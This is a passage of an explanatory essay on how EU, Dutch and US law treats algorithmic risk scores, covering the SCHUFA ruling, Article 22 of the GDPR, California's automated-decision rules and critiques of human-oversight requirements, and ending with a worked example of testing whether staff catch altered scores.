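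But that distinction does not separate statistics from machine learning either. Naive Bayes, a method long used to filter spam, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that the label depends partly on the field and on the purpose, since people mainly use classical statistics to explain and machine learning to predict. Developers built OxRec to predict.

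The inspectors put Static-99R outside the Act because people devised its scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this too. The exception for human-made rules seems meant for simple software such as a database filter, whereas Static-99R was developed from statistical research on reoffending. Some tools of this kind also exist as paper forms, which are not the "machine-based" systems that the definition requires.

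A broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in schools, banks and clinics under the Act, while a narrow one could leave out scores that affect whether someone goes to prison. The Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

The legal boundary is oddly placed for preventing misuse, because a judge can mistake "high risk" for a fact whether a computer or a committee chose the points. On the inspectors' reading, the Dutch service must already give its staff AI training for OxRec but not for Static-99R, although they get six months of training for Static-99R.

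### When producing a score is itself a decision

Data protection law applies whether or not a score counts as AI. The inspectors found that the Dutch service had not carried out privacy impact assessments for OxRec or for any of its three sexual offending tools, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

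In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the agency had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treating the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

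The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have required anyone to explain the score, because the bank was unable to and the agency would have had no duty to.

The Court set no figure for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. That is good evidence of reliance, but a high refusal rate alone can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. The score changed only five outcomes if the bank would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway because of their income, but it changed 55 if the bank would have refused only 40.

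A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data, something Eric Loomis did not get for his COMPAS score. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could help. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to see it and weigh her interests against the agency's.

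Both rulings concerned credit. Courts have not yet settled how far the same reasoning applies when a professional combines a risk score with an interview and a case file, as Dutch probation workers do.

The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to define what the human must contribute. Its 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention, which the inspectors used to judge OxRec, warns about automation bias and anchoring. In separate advice on Article 22, the regulator wrote that the official who intervenes must be able to judge whether the result is justified in the particular case. The official therefore needs to know how the software works and how it influences the final decision.

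By this standard, telling staff that they may override a score is not enough. Better training could have taught Dutch probation workers when OxRec was less reliable, but only a software change would stop the result from appearing just before their final judgement.

### Rules in the United States

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, lending and health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

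The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

California's rules therefore reward training, because a business whose staff pass all three parts of the test does not have to offer the notice or the opt-out. But the people being scored then lose those protections, even if the trained staff decide no better than the software would. The rules cover private businesses, not courts or police, so they would not have helped a defendant like Loomis.

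In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The people operating them must have enough training to interpret and act on the output. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not bind state courts or counties, which run many of the risk-scoring systems used in bail and child protection.

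### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green, an American researcher who also ran some of the experiments on how laypeople use risk scores, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The first of his two objections is that the policies give people a task that research suggests they can't perform. The policies rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, but in experiments people often follow bad advice and override good advice.

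The second is that oversight can make a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by saying that a human always decides, and if something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the people who bought or built the tool. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure for everything.

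The laws above lend some support to Green's second objection. Having a human in the process puts OxRec outside the ban on crime prediction, can put a decision outside Article 22, and exempts a Californian business from offering an opt-out. Organisations therefore have a reason to add the cheapest person who will satisfy the rule. The SCHUFA ruling and California's three-part test limit how nominal that person's role can be, but neither requires proof that the person improves the decisions.

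The evidence behind the first objection varies with the setting. Overrides mostly did harm in the bail court but often helped in Allegheny County, where call screeners could look up a family's history. This variation supports testing oversight in each workplace instead of assuming that it works or fails. Green likewise proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

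A regulator could run part of such a test with closed case files. Suppose it gives two offices the same 200 files and deliberately alters the score in 40 of them, choosing cases where the file contains enough information to reveal the error:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scores rejected | 20 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Correct scores rejected | 16 of 160 | 29 of 160 |
| All scores rejected | 36 of 200 | 36 of 200 |

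Both offices override 18% of scores. Office A rejects half of the altered scores and a tenth of the correct ones, so its staff can often tell the difference. Office B rejects both kinds at about the same rate, so its staff do about as well as they would by choosing at random. A regulator that collected only override rates, which are the easiest figures to get, would rate the two offices equally.

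Staff may read more carefully when they know they are being tested, and nobody can catch an error that leaves no trace in the file, as with most of the errors caused by OxRec's swapped formulas. The regulator would therefore also need records from everyday work, including any observable outcomes and the judgements staff made before and after seeing each score.

The test would also have to record how many minutes staff spend on each case, what information they can look up, and what happens to them if they disagree with the score. An office that passes on a quiet afternoon could fail in a normal week, when it has twice as many files.

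Even a thorough test of this kind measures only predictions. Judges also weigh blame when sentencing, so the regulator would need to ask them for their risk estimates separately from their sentences.
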